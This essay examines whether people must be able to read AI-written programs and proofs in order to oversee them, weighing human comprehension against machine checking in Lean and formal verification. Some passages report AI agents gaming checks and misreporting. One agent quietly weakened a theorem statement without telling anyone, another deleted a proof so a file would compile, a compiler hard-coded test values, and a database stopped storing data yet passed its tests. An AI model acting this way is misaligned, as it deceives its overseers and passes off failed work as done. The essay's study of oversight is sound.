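# Whether AI-written code and proofs must be readable for people to oversee them

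## What it means for code or a proof to be legible, and who has to read it

AI systems now write programs and mathematical proofs faster than people can read them. Much of this work functions, in that the programs pass their tests or the proofs pass a proof checker, which is software that verifies every logical step. *Lean Census* (2026) reports that AI systems write whole libraries in the proof language Lean, some of them millions of lines long, with little human review. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof whose new ideas mathematicians have not yet explained (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

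If nobody can follow a program that passes its tests or a proof that passes the checker, that may cause no problem on the day it is accepted. The trouble comes later, when somebody has to find out why the program charged a customer twice, or wants to use the proof's method on a related problem. How serious that is depends on what people still have to do with the artifact (a finished piece of work that outlives the session that made it) and whether they can do it without reading it. This directly affects oversight, meaning people's ability to judge, correct and refuse what an AI system produces, both when they accept it and afterwards.

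### Readability, comprehension and checkability

Code or a proof is legible to the extent that a competent person can work out, in reasonable time, what it does and why its maker built it that way. Software researchers often use the word more narrowly. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021) uses it for visual matters such as spacing, indentation and line breaks. Legibility in the broad sense depends on both the text and the person reading it, and those two factors need separate names.

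Readability is a property of the text and depends on features such as length, naming and structure. *How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (2023) summarises work by Posnett and colleagues, who compare readability to syntax and understandability to meaning. Comprehension is what a particular reader has understood. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) defines it as a person's deliberate attempt to infer what code means, together with how far the attempt succeeds. That meaning includes what the code does, what it should do and what its author intended, and a reader can get one of these right and miss the others. Researchers measure comprehension with questions or tasks, but Wyrich warns that the common measures mostly do not correlate with one another, so two experiments on "understanding" may not have measured the same thing.

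Code or a proof is checkable if a mechanical procedure can establish that it is correct, whether or not anyone understands it. Correctness is always relative to some standard. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down. A formal proof about a program covers every case, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program must do.

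An artifact can have any of these without the others. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, describes trying AlphaProof, a proof-writing system from Google DeepMind, on a small fact about the Riemann zeta function that a number theorist sees almost at once. The system produced a very long proof that even an expert could barely follow. Kontorovich accepted it because the proof checker Lean verified it. He already knew why the fact was true and did not plan to put the code in a shared library, so he had less need to read the proof. By contrast, colleagues can read a proof in an ordinary mathematics paper, but no proof checker can verify it until someone translates it into a formal language.

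A tangled script is probably clear to the programmer who wrote it last week but not to the colleague who inherits it next year. Wyrich points out that a reader may not understand even readable code. Someone new to insurance can read every line of a neatly written premium calculation without knowing whether the formula is right.

### Four tasks that may need a reader

People return to code or a proof to decide whether to accept it, find out why it failed, change it, or audit it for safety. Reading is already a large part of this work. Wyrich describes two field studies from the 2010s in which developers spent about 70 and 58 percent of their time understanding programs.

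A reviewer deciding whether to accept code or a proof has to understand it well enough to reject it. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) proposes an interface for supervising coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run programs themselves. Its approach to oversight depends on the supervisor knowing the project well enough to tell when to intervene. It also cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues whose participants found generated code difficult to review and often relied on test results instead.

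Debugging starts from a symptom and works back to a cause. The psychologist David Gilmore, whose account Wyrich discusses, holds that programmers find a bug by noticing a mismatch between their picture of the program and their picture of the problem. If so, someone with no picture of the program has nothing to compare. But the picture need not include every line. A practitioner in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) had given up on understanding every line and instead wanted to be able to diagnose and reconstruct systems when needed, with the help of logs, visualisation and layers of abstraction. This is one person's working rule, and the example doesn't show how well it works in a serious failure.

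Anyone who changes code or a proof needs to know what depends on the part they are changing. In an experiment by Littman and colleagues, also described in Wyrich's history, developers who traced the flow of data through a whole program did better at modifying it than those who read only the parts that seemed relevant. Proofs need changing too, because one that compiled last year can stop compiling when someone revises a definition it uses.

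A safety auditor looks for behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, a login routine might skip the password check for one account name. Tests based on the requirements wouldn't include that name, so the routine would pass them all. The auditor may also have no known failure to trace back through the code.

### How people review a pull request

Most shared software projects require a review before accepting changes to their code. A contributor, who may be a person or a coding agent, works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the shared version. The reviewer sees which lines the proposal adds and removes, usually next to the results of automatic tests. *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, explains that the reviewer can comment, approve, or ask for improvements first. If the proposal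 changes significantly after approval, the reviewer can withdraw the approval and the proposal then needs a new review.

Large organisations divide the work of reviewing code. According to the book on engineering practice that Google hosts on its Abseil site, a change that needs more than one approval usually goes first to a fellow engineer, who checks that it is correct. It then goes to the owner of that part of the code or to a readability reviewer. The owner considers whether the change belongs there and doesn't need to examine each line closely.

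Google's guide for reviewers is stricter about the engineer's part. Reviewers should in general look at every line and make sure they understand all the code, and if it is too hard to read, they should ask the developer to clarify it before continuing. They may skim some material, such as data files and "generated code", but not anything a human wrote. That distinction made sense when generated code meant the predictable output of a fixed program, but it doesn't make clear whether reviewers may skim a function that an AI system wrote and no human has read.

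### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, a system in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and the two are separate pieces of text:

```lean
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof comes after the `:=`, and here it is a single instruction to check that both sides evaluate to the same thing. For a hard theorem, the proof may run to thousands of lines while the statement stays short.

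People mostly write Lean proofs with tactics, which are small programs that search for or assemble the argument. Lean turns the result into a detailed proof term and passes it to the kernel, a small program that only checks such terms. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. People can therefore ignore how the proof was found. *What is the kernel?* notes that the kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and recheck an exported proof.

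Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a clear proof counts the same as a convoluted one. The Lean tutorial chapter *Propositions and Proofs* calls this rule proof irrelevance.

Lean can establish that a statement has been proved but not that it is the statement its author intended, a distinction that *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, makes explicitly. Kontorovich gives an example in which a contest problem asks for the set of all whole numbers with some property, and a careless translator writes, "there is a set equal to the set of numbers with this property." The proof only has to name that same set, so the checker accepts it even though nobody has solved the problem. A faithful statement has the same meaning as the informal theorem or requirement, and somebody has to judge whether it does. Even with certified proofs, a referee would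 still have to review the definitions, as Rothgang (2026) reminds mathematicians in *Introduction to Mathlib*.

Those definitions mostly come from mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. Rothgang counts about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it, from 770 contributors. Sixty people review proposals, including 28 maintainers who can accept them.

A library like mathlib can reduce how much there is to read. Kontorovich takes a textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, a few lines long, and has the AI model Claude break it into steps for Lean, which produces a formal version of 140 lines. An author who knows mathlib can replace all of it with one citation. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) proposes that one obvious measure of how comprehensible a proof is is its size relative to a library its readers share, and that an AI system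 can make a proof harder to follow by not defining recurring patterns. This helps explain why mathlib's reviewers still read work that the kernel has already accepted. They want definitions that experts have audited and code that others can maintain.

### A constructed example: overlapping bookings

The following example is constructed. A program for booking rooms has to decide whether two bookings overlap. A booking that ends at 10 does not overlap with one that starts at 10. The plain version compares the times directly:

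```python
def overlaps(a_start, a_end, b_start, b_end):
    return a_start < b_end and b_start < a_end
```

Each booking must start before the other ends. A longer version gets there by a different route:

```python
def overlaps(a_start, a_end, b_start, b_end):
    p = sorted([(a_start, 1), (a_end, 0), (b_start, 1), (b_end, 0)])
    d = 0
    for _, k in p:
        d += 2 * k - 1
        if d > 1:
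            return True
    return False
```

This one puts the four times in order and walks along them, adding one when a booking begins and subtracting one when a booking ends. If the count ever reaches two, the bookings overlap. The project has four tests:

| Bookings | Overlap under the old rule | Overlap under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 and 11–12 | no | no |
| 9–11 and 10–12 | yes | yes |
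| 9–12 and 10–11 | yes | yes |
| 9–10 and 10–11 | no | yes |

Both versions pass all four tests under the old rule, but they differ on a case that no test covers. If one booking runs from 9 to 9, perhaps because a user made a mistake, and another runs from 8 to 10, the plain version returns "yes" and the long one returns "no".

Now the owner decides that bookings that touch should count as overlapping, because the cleaners need time in between. In the plain version, the editor changes both `<` signs to `<=`. If the editor changes only the second sign, the code will pass all four tests but still give a wrong answer when the later booking comes first. But the line is short, and any reviewer can see that the two signs differ.

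The long version has no line about touching bookings, where one ends just as the next begins. The rule for them comes from the choice of 0 and 1 as labels. When two times are equal, Python sorts the smaller label first, so endings come before beginnings and the count falls before it rises. To reverse the rule, the editor has to swap the labels and also reverse the sign of `2 * k - 1`, which uses the same labels to change the count. Swapping the labels alone makes the function return "no" for everything. Changing `d > 1` to `d >= 1`, which may look like the natural fix, makes every pair of bookings overlap.

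The tests catch both of these mistakes, so a bad edit probably would not get through, but they don't show the editor where the rule is. An editor in a hurry might well leave the loop alone and put a new line before it that returns "yes" whenever one booking ends exactly as the other starts. This edit passes the tests and gives the right answer for any ordinary pair of bookings. But it leaves the old rule in the code and adds an exception to it, so the next person to edit the function has to work out both.

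One comment explaining that endings sort before beginnings, so that touching bookings do not count as overlapping, would have saved most of this effort. Not knowing why the code is so long is a bigger problem for the editor than the length itself. There may have been a good reason, since the counting method extends to any number of bookings at once, but the editor cannot tell from the code whether anybody wanted that.

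### Three views on who has to read

People disagree about how much of an AI-written program or proof a human must read. Some think somebody must understand the work before anyone accepts it. The Association for Human Mathematics complains in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI companies rank technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. Others think a machine check against a precise statement can replace reading the work, so that people need to read only the statement and its definitions. Still others think AI reviewers can do most of the reading, while people look at the parts the reviewers flag.

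## The view that someone must understand what is accepted

Long before AI systems wrote code, some computer scientists and mathematicians held that a person has to understand a program or a proof before others rely on it. One reason is that work nobody understands may be wrong in a way that no mechanical check catches. The other is that somebody has to answer for the work, repair it and build on it, even if a perfect checker has shown that it is correct.

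### The 1979 argument

In the 1970s, researchers in program verification hoped to make software reliable by proving in formal logic that each program met its specification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that this would fail because it was based on a mistaken view of mathematics. Mathematicians almost never write out a fully formal derivation. Their confidence in a theorem comes from what other people do with its proof.

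A mathematician usually first explains a proof to a colleague at a blackboard. If the colleague finds it believable, the mathematician writes it up and circulates it. Referees and then other readers look for faults. Readers who accept the proof put it in their own terms, which often produces new proofs of the same theorem. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Others generalise the theorem, use it as a step in a larger proof, or apply it in engineering, such as building bridges. Each use is another chance to find a mistake, and the theorem counts as established after enough uses have revealed none.

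De Millo and colleagues knew that this process is slow and fallible. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. They cared that mathematicians' "errors are corrected, not by formal symbolic logic, but by other mathematicians."

They argued that a program verification cannot go through the same process because it is long without being deep. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification made up of small substitutions, containing no idea anyone would want to tell a colleague. Nobody would read such verifications, so nobody would restate, generalise or borrow from them, and a person "believes them blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all." Trust could not build up over the years either, because real programs keep changing and a verification of one version need not hold for a version that differs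 by a single line.

De Millo and colleagues went too far when they predicted that an automatic verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program, because every complex human artifact has flaws. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of proof by a forensic psychiatrist who works with Lean, describes a counterexample. Several proof checkers accepted the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and two of them have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. But a proof checker has a short, stable specification, whereas De Millo and colleagues were thinking of systems like the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. Leslie Lamport, commenting on the *Letter to the Editor* he sent to the same journal in 1979, credits them with excellent observations but complains that they argued only against the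 most naive supporters of verification.

People also rely every day on the machine instructions that compilers produce from source code, though few programmers ever look at them. De Millo and colleagues thought that people could trust general tools that many others had used and examined, and they didn't object to engineers using numerical algorithms that worked for reasons nobody could explain. By that standard, a compiler has gone through a social process even though its output has not. The compiler also applies fixed rules to source code that somebody can read. An AI system writes something new each time, often from a loose request, so its past successes are weaker evidence about the next program.

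### The 2026 restatement

Two of the three, DeMillo and Lipton, returned to the argument after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they write that "correctness is not comprehension" and that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all." Their case has three parts, which they call specification, regress and utility.

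Specification, the step from an informal idea to a formal definition, can go wrong. Euler's formula for a solid with flat faces is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where the letters count its corners, edges and faces. Euler took for granted that such a solid has no holes or inner cavities. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about another century to find a definition that excluded these cases. An AI system that writes its own definitions could make a similar mistake and then give a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

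This is the problem of faithful statements again, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that only a person's unaided judgement can settle it. But it is a reason to read the statement and its definitions, not the proof. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and Fukui reports that people used two independent tools to compare it with the proved theorem. The Riemann proof disproves DeMillo and Lipton's expectation that, for truly interesting theorems, the definitions would never settle and formal provers would always report failure.

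Regress is the problem that whatever checks a proof must itself be checked. DeMillo and Lipton list what a mathematician has to trust in order to accept a Lean proof: the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The kernel belongs on this list, but the model's reasoning does not, because the kernel checks its result. They report that in 2026 the kernel accepted invalid AI-written proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, and that an independent checker called Nanoda missed the errors too. Running several checkers makes it less likely that they all miss the same error, but cannot rule it out.

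The regress also applies to a program that its owner has read from start to finish. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 warning that inspecting code is not enough to make it trustworthy, because the tools that compile and run it may be compromised.

Human readers also miss errors. Fukui gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not check all its computations. A formal proof completed in 2014 verified the result. Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publishing it, and concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments. Defenders of the 1979 argument can reply that refereeing is only an early filter and that criticism continues as people use a result, but Voevodsky's lemma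 had survived some of that later criticism too.

Readers who understand a proof can still catch some errors. Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, held that people are poor at checking whether a proof is formally correct but good at sensing where it might be weak. He gave Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of experts coming to believe a proof from its main ideas, long before they could check the details. The experts were right about the theorem, but a referee's questions exposed a gap in the proof that took about a year to repair. Even so, once people have settled what the statement should be, a well-tested checker's approval is probably better evidence than a referee's that the proof is correct.

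In the third part of their argument, on utility, DeMillo and Lipton grant that the statement and the checker are both perfect and ask what use an unreadable proof would be. They answer that it conveys a single bit, verified or not verified, whereas a proof is valuable for the techniques other people can take from it and use elsewhere. They underrate how useful that bit can be. Number theorists have many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then so is this". DeMillo and Lipton point out that such results are valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. But anyone who wants the conclusion needs to know that the hypothesis is true, and an unread proof can establish that. It cannot give them a method for the next problem, and on this point the argument is hard to answer.

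### A program as knowledge in people's heads

The best-known version of this view for software is about changing and repairing programs. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, which he called a theory, and that the program text is secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is written that way. They can also see how a requested change resembles something the program already does.

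Naur supported this with two cases. In the first, one group had written a compiler and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, extensive documentation and personal advice from the first group. In several major instances it still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, although the existing structure already offered a simple solution that the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw this at once. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless. The editor of the booking program who puts an exception in front of the loop, instead of changing the rule inside it, does the same thing on a small scale.

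The second case was a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could solve easily.

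Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, a program that a coding agent wrote and no person has studied is dead from the start, although its owner may be happy with it for years.

Two cases cannot show how often this happens; that would take experiments on comprehension. They do suggest that readable code is not enough, since the second group had the code and its documentation and still went wrong. Naur thought that nobody could rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, and that a new team should usually discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. Coding agents make starting afresh much easier, but they too leave a program that nobody understands the reasons behind.

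Naur believed that only people could hold the theory of a program, because holding it takes a sense of similarity that nobody can reduce to rules. That reason is weaker now that coding agents modify programs without anyone giving them such rules. An agent might hold enough of the theory to make the next change, so anyone who thinks a person must also hold it needs another reason.

### Answering for what a machine wrote

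The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that if machines cannot be accountable, people have to be able to understand what the machines produce. With AI systems, reviewing code now takes longer than writing it, and the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting when he wrote. A team could let machines review the machines' work and have people approve the results each morning, but by his argument people would still have to be able to understand the code. He does not think earlier changes in programming show otherwise. High-level languages spared programmers from writing machine-level instructions, but engineers still had to understand memory delays and how an algorithm's resource use grows.

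Taking responsibility for something may not require understanding it, and Ronacher himself gives a counterexample. Once factories took over weaving, the factory, rather than the individual weaver, was responsible for a bad piece of cloth, and it replaced the cloth. Software might go the same way, though he admits he doesn't know how people would then take responsibility for it.

Replacing faulty cloth works because the faults are easy to see and do little harm. If a bank's program sends out wrong payments for a month, the bank has to find out which payments were wrong and why, even if it replaces the program. The bank's owners can pay compensation without understanding the code, but somebody has to explain the failure and prevent the next one. Ronacher's argument is convincing about the duty to explain and prevent failures, but it doesn't establish how much of the code that person must have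 understood beforehand.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Thurston wrote of mathematics, "What we are producing is human understanding." When Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought this had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that they wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

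As a young man, Thurston quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in a compressed style that assumed background few readers shared. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed the difficulty of learning from his papers and the impression that he had left others little credit to earn. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) tells a similar story about a theorem he announced on a conference slide and never wrote up. He thinks that claiming it removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. Each story is one person's recollection and concerns human work, but they suggest that a result nobody can follow may discourage people from explaining it.

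*Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (Kontorovich, 2023) imagines two ways AI might settle the Riemann hypothesis. One is a beautiful proof that people could follow. The other, which Kontorovich called a nightmare, is a dense and incomprehensible proof a million lines long, which mathematicians like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand. He considered both distant science fiction. The proof that arrived three years later was more than 17 times as long as the one in his nightmare. According to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026), Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who produced it with Claude, also had an AI-written draft of 250,000 pages, which he kept back as "slop".

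Kontorovich had added in a footnote that another AI system might digest such a proof and explain it. Fukui reports that this work produced a rewritten version about 150 times shorter within five days, followed by a 265-page guide for human readers that leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved. The forecast of a lifetime of puzzling now looks too gloomy for the Riemann hypothesis, because many people are eager to work on it, but that is not true of a routine lemma. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, asks what will happen to mathematical understanding if systems can prove lemmas at the push of a button and the proofs are terrible.

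Nobody who holds this view expects every user to understand everything. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), calls believing a Lean certificate basically an appeal to authority, but mathematicians also appeal to authority whenever they cite a paper they haven't read. Thurston was suspicious of this habit as a graduate student. He was reassured because he could ask about any result he doubted, and people could explain it or send him to someone who could.

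DeMillo and Lipton propose a test of this kind. They want an AI company to pick one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable proposals for short talks, and send somebody who can explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions. They do not want to outlaw Lean proofs, any more than long and boring calculations. Alpöge wrote when he released the Riemann proof that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding it. At such a meeting he could have defended the statement, but probably not the whole argument.

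## The view that a machine check can replace reading

Some engineers see no need to read a program if they can defend its short specification as correct and a checker they trust confirms that the program meets it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography, which people can check without trusting whoever produced it.

mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* applies this to code review. Function names and comments also summarise code, but nothing forces them to stay accurate, so a reviewer cannot rely on them. The blogger had Claude write a fast routine for raising a number to a power in SPARK, a language that keeps a routine's contract in a separate file from its body. The contract is one line, which requires the result to equal the base raised to the exponent. The body took about 50 lines, many of them hints for the proving tool that compares it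 with the contract. In a review, the blogger would read only the contract file, about a quarter of the code, and glance at the rest to make sure the agent hadn't cheated.

However, SPARK contracts cannot express how long a program takes to run. This routine exists because it needs far fewer multiplications than a loop that repeatedly multiplies by the base, but that slower loop would meet the same contract.

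### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the check to be reliable. For a verified program, that means the specification, the checker, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. The checker rejects a program that violates the specification, but the check may still succeed if the trusted base contains an error. Advocates propose that people read the trusted base instead of the program, so they want it to be small enough to read in full.

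They also want independent versions of the checker. Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Lean's checking still had faults in 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

The rest of the base is usually much larger than the checker. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that its compression works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the code after the theorems and documentation had been removed to hide that it had been verified. The agent ran the code more than 105 million times on generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover: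 a way to crash the part that reads ZIP archives, and a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. The proofs may not be the only reason the verified code did well, since the Lean language prevents many memory errors in unverified code too.

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove properties of the compiled program, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the approach but still considers the trusted base huge, because it includes mathematical models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Somebody has to check that those models match how the processor and Linux actually behave.

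### A compiler proof that its author did not write

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an April 2026 essay by the compiler researcher Zoe Paraskevopoulou, describes one person's progress with this approach. Paraskevopoulou looks forward to AI systems that write a program together with a proof that it is correct. A proof assistant would check the proof, and a compiler that people had already proved correct would translate the program. Users would then need to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

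Paraskevopoulou's own experiment concerned one step of a compiler for programs written in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The step gives every intermediate result a name, so that "compute *f* of *g* of *x*" becomes "let *y* be *g* of *x*, then compute *f* of *y*". This must not change what the program computes. Human experts had spent several months proving that a related step met the same requirement. Paraskevopoulou had tried to write the proof for this step by hand, but gave up because it was complex and took too long.

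Paraskevopoulou's 2026 paper *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes using the coding agent Claude Code to adapt the earlier proof in February 2026. The agent produced about 7,800 lines in four days, compared with 5,300 for the human proof. It needed 114 prompts. Some were just "Carry on please," while a few others contained mathematical ideas that got it past a hard case. Paraskevopoulou edited only two commands in the proof code by hand, both near the end of one file.

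The theorem is that if the original program finishes with a result, the compiled program finishes with a matching one. It does not cover programs meant to run forever, such as servers, so it would still hold if the compiler turned one into a program that stops. The earlier proof's technique for such programs assumes that compiling never reduces the number of steps, but here a program that took three steps could take two after compilation. When the agent ran into this problem, it removed the condition about steps from the statement it was proving and didn't report the problem. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change later, while proving the top-level theorem. On another occasion, the agent got a file to compile by deleting the proof it was supposed to fix.

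Paraskevopoulou concluded that people still have to review both the statements and the bodies of the proofs, which is more than the April essay's vision would require. The incident is a weaker reason for reading the bodies than it may seem, because the altered statement was a step towards the final theorem. If a person writes the final theorem and its definitions, and the checker accepts a complete proof of exactly that theorem, a weakened step cannot make the theorem false. It can only waste time if the last part of the proof then fails. A reviewer must still check that the proof is complete, but software can search for gaps. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), an engineer trying out Lean confirmed that the AI-written proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof.

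The final theorem is short, but a reader who doesn't already know its definitions must read those too, including the rules of two programming languages and what it means for two results to match. Paraskevopoulou had worked on the compiler for years, and it already had formal definitions of both languages. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs* leaves open whether the method would work without such an expert or without a similar proof to copy.

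### De Moura's case for proof over testing

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues for proof on a much larger scale. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he argues that human review was not very reliable even before AI systems sped up coding. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of code review.

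His main example is an AI system that rewrites an encryption library. The new code passes every test, but one branch depends on the secret key, so some keys take slightly longer to process. An attacker who measures the time can learn something about the key. Ordinary tests compare outputs, so they would miss this, and de Moura thinks reviewers would too. An attempt to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would fail and reveal the problem, but only if somebody has included timing in the specification. A proof that the library encrypts and decrypts correctly would succeed despite the leak.

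De Moura also worries about programs that fit their tests too closely. He describes a C compiler, written by AI agents, that hard-coded values to pass its tests. An attacker who can read the tests could likewise plant a bug that avoids them. A proof covers every input, so it leaves no untested cases in which to hide a violation of the specification.

This makes specifications the main work for engineers, and de Moura suggests a shortcut. A person and an AI system write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct. The AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer. People then need to read only the slow program. For the room-booking function, the one-line version could serve as the specification for any longer one.

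He presents lean-zip as evidence that AI systems can already do much of this. Its main theorem, as of February 2026, is that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The requirement takes one line and the proof takes 32,000, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026). The size limit served only to make the proof easier for the agent, and a user who read only the plain-English requirement would not know about it.

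The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because a compressor and decompressor that both left their input unchanged would satisfy it. The lean-zip project also ran zlib's existing tests, which would have caught such a program. De Moura, whose example this is, calls testing and proof complementary.

### Relying on tests alone

Many developers who no longer read their code have tests but no proof. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that breaks shell commands into their parts. Netclaw, an AI assistant with thousands of active installations, uses it to decide whether a command matches a pattern its user has already approved. If ShellSyntaxTree misreads a command, Netclaw may run a command the user never approved. AI agents write the code, sometimes unattended for days, and Stannard rarely looks at it.

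Stannard gives three reasons why this works. The task is narrow, since the program only has to identify the structure of a command and can reject any that are too complicated. Testing is quick, since the project can run its collection of thousands of commands, many taken from real use, in under a minute. Stannard also develops Netclaw, and so learns of mistakes quickly, and they become new tests. Stannard still reads the guide for developers who use the program, and checks whether Netclaw keeps asking for approval it shouldn't need.

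Stannard calls this verification rather than testing because it aims to be exhaustive, but admits that no collection can include every possible command. An attacker would look for a command unlike any in the collection. User feedback is probably uneven too, because users will notice when Netclaw asks an unnecessary question but may not notice when it silently runs a command it should have stopped.

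A program can pass its tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover. It can also fail in ways the tests don't measure, even on the inputs they use. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The altered database still passed every test. The tests' expected answers may also be wrong, especially if whoever wrote the tests misunderstood the task in the same way as whoever wrote the code.

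A formal proof covers the other inputs, within the limits stated in the theorem, but it can't catch a requirement that nobody specified or that everybody misunderstood. Stannard thinks people should read most AI-written code. Applications for ordinary users handle private data and connect to many other systems, so testing them takes a lot of work.

### Requirements that nobody writes down

Ordinary software has many requirements that its owners would struggle to list. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's implicit rules, which automated tools rarely detect because nothing crashes. People have to make choices about even a simple component, such as the queue in Tolmach and Klaus's *The proof is in the spec* (2026), which several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about the queue, somebody has to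 decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived and what should happen if the computer runs out of memory.

Some requirements can't be stated formally. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what the engine should do, but no formula determines whether the seat is comfortable. Maintainability is similar. Both versions of the booking function meet the same specification for ordinary bookings, so a proof of that specification wouldn't show which is easier to change.

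Other requirements are easy to state but very long. A full specification of the French railway payroll that De Millo and colleagues mentioned would have to include every pay rate. De Moura's shortcut doesn't help much here, because even a slow payroll program would need the same rules. Reading the whole specification might save a reviewer little time compared with reading the program.

The most worrying omission from a specification is a ban on unwanted extra behaviour. If the specification requires only that the right password always lets a user in, a login routine that skips the password check for one account still satisfies it. Even if the specification adds that nobody else can get in, the routine could still send a copy of each password to a stranger. Each prohibition is easy to write, but somebody has to think of it first.

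Advocates reply that a specification need not be complete to be useful. People can specify the critical properties and have those proved for every input. Anthropic's study of the 123 libraries did this. Its theorems cover crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, not whether each library does its job well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 places where existing fuzz tests enter the libraries. During the study, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, which is good evidence that proof adds something even to heavily tested code.

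Google DeepMind took a similar approach to the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof is about 6.5 million lines long but covers a small program for one-to-one messaging rather than the whole Signal library. Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reports that people had to check only about one percent of the code base. If that means one percent of the proof code, it is still about 65,000 lines, much more than the one-line theorems that make this view attractive.

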